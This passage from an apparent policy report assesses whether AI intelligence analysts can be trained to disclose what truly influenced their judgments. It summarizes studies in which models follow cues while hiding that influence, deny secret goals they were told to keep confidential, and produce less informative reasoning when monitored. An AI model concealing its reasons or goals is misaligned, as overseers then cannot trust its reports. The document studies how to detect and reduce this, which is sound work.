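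An agency could reduce this drawback by working in two stages. The AI analyst would first reach a judgment and record its reasons without knowing who had asked. A second model would then add the implications for the official, but could not change the judgment, the confidence level or the reasons. The agency could also withhold the previous assessment until the second stage, so that the comparison under Standard 7 would be between two judgments reached separately. It can't withhold every influence, because the AI analyst needs to know a source's nationality and possible motives to judge how reliable it is.

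### Training a model to mention influences

Developers can train a model to be less influenced or to disclose more of what influences it, and the two goals can conflict. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

To train disclosure, the researchers collected cases where a cue changed the model's answer but the model didn't mention the cue. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, then trained Llama on the edited versions. In the other approach, consistency training, they trained Llama to reason about a question with a cue as it would without one. Both approaches used only two types of cue in training. The researchers then tested five other types, before and after a round of reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded the model for following cues to wrong answers.

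| Earlier training | Disclosure rate before | Hidden influence before | Disclosure rate after | Hidden influence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| To mention cues | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| To resist cues | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |

Consistency training initially produced the fewest cases of hidden influence, because the model rarely followed the cues. Once later training rewarded following the cues, the model followed them almost every time and almost never admitted it. An agency that adopted a model trained only to resist influence would therefore have little warning if a later update undid that resistance.

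Resisting every cue is also the wrong goal for an analyst, because some cues, such as a central banker's remark, are often good ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem in its title.

The 94 percent figure calls for some caution because, by the end of the reinforcement learning, the model followed the cues every time and could score well by always mentioning them. Earlier in training, when it followed only some cues, its disclosures indicated moderately well which ones had influenced it. The researchers also acknowledge that the five new types of cue were fairly similar to the two used in training.

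Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, designed the reward to discourage over-disclosure. They added a word or phrase to a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the addition if its answer changed, or for not mentioning it if its answer stayed the same. In their example, a model first decides that Jordan stayed late to be helpful. After the researchers insert the word "secretly," it decides that Jordan wanted to take credit, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

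Training two small models raised the correlation between how much something influenced an answer and whether the model mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. The improvement carried over much less well to a different kind of influence. Training Llama on neutral insertions made it somewhat better at disclosing the influence of the user's opinions, but training it on opinions did not help it disclose neutral insertions. The other model, Qwen3-8B, showed no transfer in either direction.

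Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this well but still left the insertion out of their explanations. Developers may therefore have to train a model separately to recognize what influenced it and to include that in its explanations.

Some methods seem to generalize without training on hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. The model disclosed the hints more than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, although both followed them about equally often. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) altered three models' activations to encourage disclosure. This worked reliably only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B, where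 the effect extended across types of cue and sets of questions.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues warn that rewarding a chain of thought for how it looks to a monitor can make it less informative.

### Training explanations to predict behavior

Hase and Potts rewarded explanations for helping a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case.

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
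2. A second model reads the first chain of thought and predicts the answer to the other version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to say how the cue affected it, until the prediction succeeds or ten attempts have failed.
4. The researchers train the model toward the successful explanations and away from the misleading ones.

In one example, a user had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and suggested that this was morally acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called it a minor matter. After training, it gave the same answer, but first reasoned that the act was wrong and wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. The answer was no better, but a reader could now see what had produced it.

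On one set of logic questions, the second model went from identifying 12 percent of cue-influenced answers to identifying 87 percent, while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. The gains extended to six types of cue that the researchers had excluded from training, where Qwen3-235B's score for how well its reasoning revealed a cue's influence rose from 35 to 70 out of 100.

The method was much less effective for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Training raised the score for these cues from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favor of an answer rose from 34 to 72. This matters because an assessment also has to explain why it rejected the alternatives. A model might learn to disclose that the central banker's remark led it to predict devaluation, but still omit the report that led it to rule out controls on moving money abroad.

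Hase and Potts also trained models on broader changes, such as asking the same question about a different object, but predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training on cues did not carry over to these broader changes, or vice versa. An agency that wanted models to disclose the influence of report order, earlier judgments and requesters' opinions would probably need training examples of each, and would have to test the result on real files.

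### Asking for a separate report

A developer can train the model to answer questions about an assessment it has already written, without changing the assessment itself. Agencies could keep these answers for reviewers, so the model would not have to explain its biases in a document meant for a policymaker.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. Its predictions were completely correct 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for an untrained copy. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1 percent after the same training, so the copy seems to have had some advantage in explaining the model it was copied from. But the hints all had the same simple form, and the researchers warn that in high-stakes settings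 people must check such reports with more rigorous methods.

Karvonen and colleagues used more varied examples, drawn from unexpected behavior in real conversations. They showed models a proposed edit to the prompt and trained them to say whether the edit would change their behavior. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on a hint test absent from their training. Training them to give open-ended explanations produced mixed results.

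An agency may therefore do better to ask "Would you still judge an attack likely without the intercepted order?" than "Why did you judge an attack likely?" Removing the order and running the task again could give a more reliable answer. The model's prediction would be most useful for a large file, where the agency could use it to choose which of several hundred reports to test first.

The directive also calls for identifying which sources matter most, which is a matter of degree. The closest experiment, in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between items such as apartments using randomly assigned weights for five attributes. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, and training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. For preferences the researchers had not instilled, training raised GPT-4o's correlation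 from 0.46 to 0.71. But each choice listed the same five attributes as plain numbers, whereas an intelligence file contains overlapping reports of uncertain reliability.

A model also has to be willing to report what it knows. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having such a goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed falsely, although it often gave only some of the details.

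The generalization from simple factual errors to concealed goals is unusually broad. But the secret goal was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. An AI analyst swayed by the order of the reports may have no written statement of that influence to repeat. The trained model also denied or refused more often when the researchers began with an open-ended question. It still pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before, so someone has to ask the AI analyst about its reasons and act on the answer before the assessment goes out.

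### Changing what the assessment claims

An agency that can't make a model's explanations reliable can still stop presenting them as the model's real reasons. One way is to attach the results of a counterfactual test. In the earlier example, the agency could report that the model judged an attack likely in 75 percent of drafts, but in 40 percent without the two ammunition reports. This would give the reader evidence of what the judgment depends on that doesn't come from the model's own account.

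Testing short prompts is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $2 investigating each behavior, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. Testing an assessment that draws on a large file would cost more. Reading the model's internal activations would probably be a poor substitute for testing, because Karvonen and colleagues found that none of three tools for doing so helped another model predict whether an edit would change a model's behavior.

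The main objection is that test results are easy to misread. A policymaker might mistake a result of "40 percent" for the chance of an attack, or assume that a factor nobody tested had no effect. Results could also reveal a source's value to anyone who obtained the assessment, for example by showing that the judgment would not hold without one intercepted call. An agency could give the full results to its reviewers and tell policymakers only which group of reports the judgment depends on most.

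If the test shows that the requester's opinion changed the judgment, the agency should remove the opinion and run the task again, rather than send out the draft with the test result attached.

The other option is to label the written justification as an argument for the judgment, not offered as an account of how the AI system reached it. Adding this label takes almost no effort, works with any model, and gives readers more information than the existing notice that AI helped produce a document. It also fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people check an answer. A policymaker could evaluate the argument based on the reserves without assuming that the reserves were why the AI system wrote "probably."

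Readers may soon stop noticing a label that appears on every product, though, and developers would have less reason to improve their models if agencies accepted the disclaimer. It would also be hard to reconcile with Standard 1, under which an assessment should identify the sources behind its judgment. Saying that the sources are unknown would be more candid than naming the wrong one, but readers would still lack the information the standard is meant to provide.

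The label suits some parts of an assessment better than others. An argument that falling reserves make devaluation more likely can be sound without any claim about the model. But a linchpin assumption requires such a claim, because readers use it to decide when to discard the judgment. Before calling an assumption a linchpin, the agency would have to run a counterfactual test on it, or have an officer work through the evidence and adopt both the judgment and the assumption as their own.
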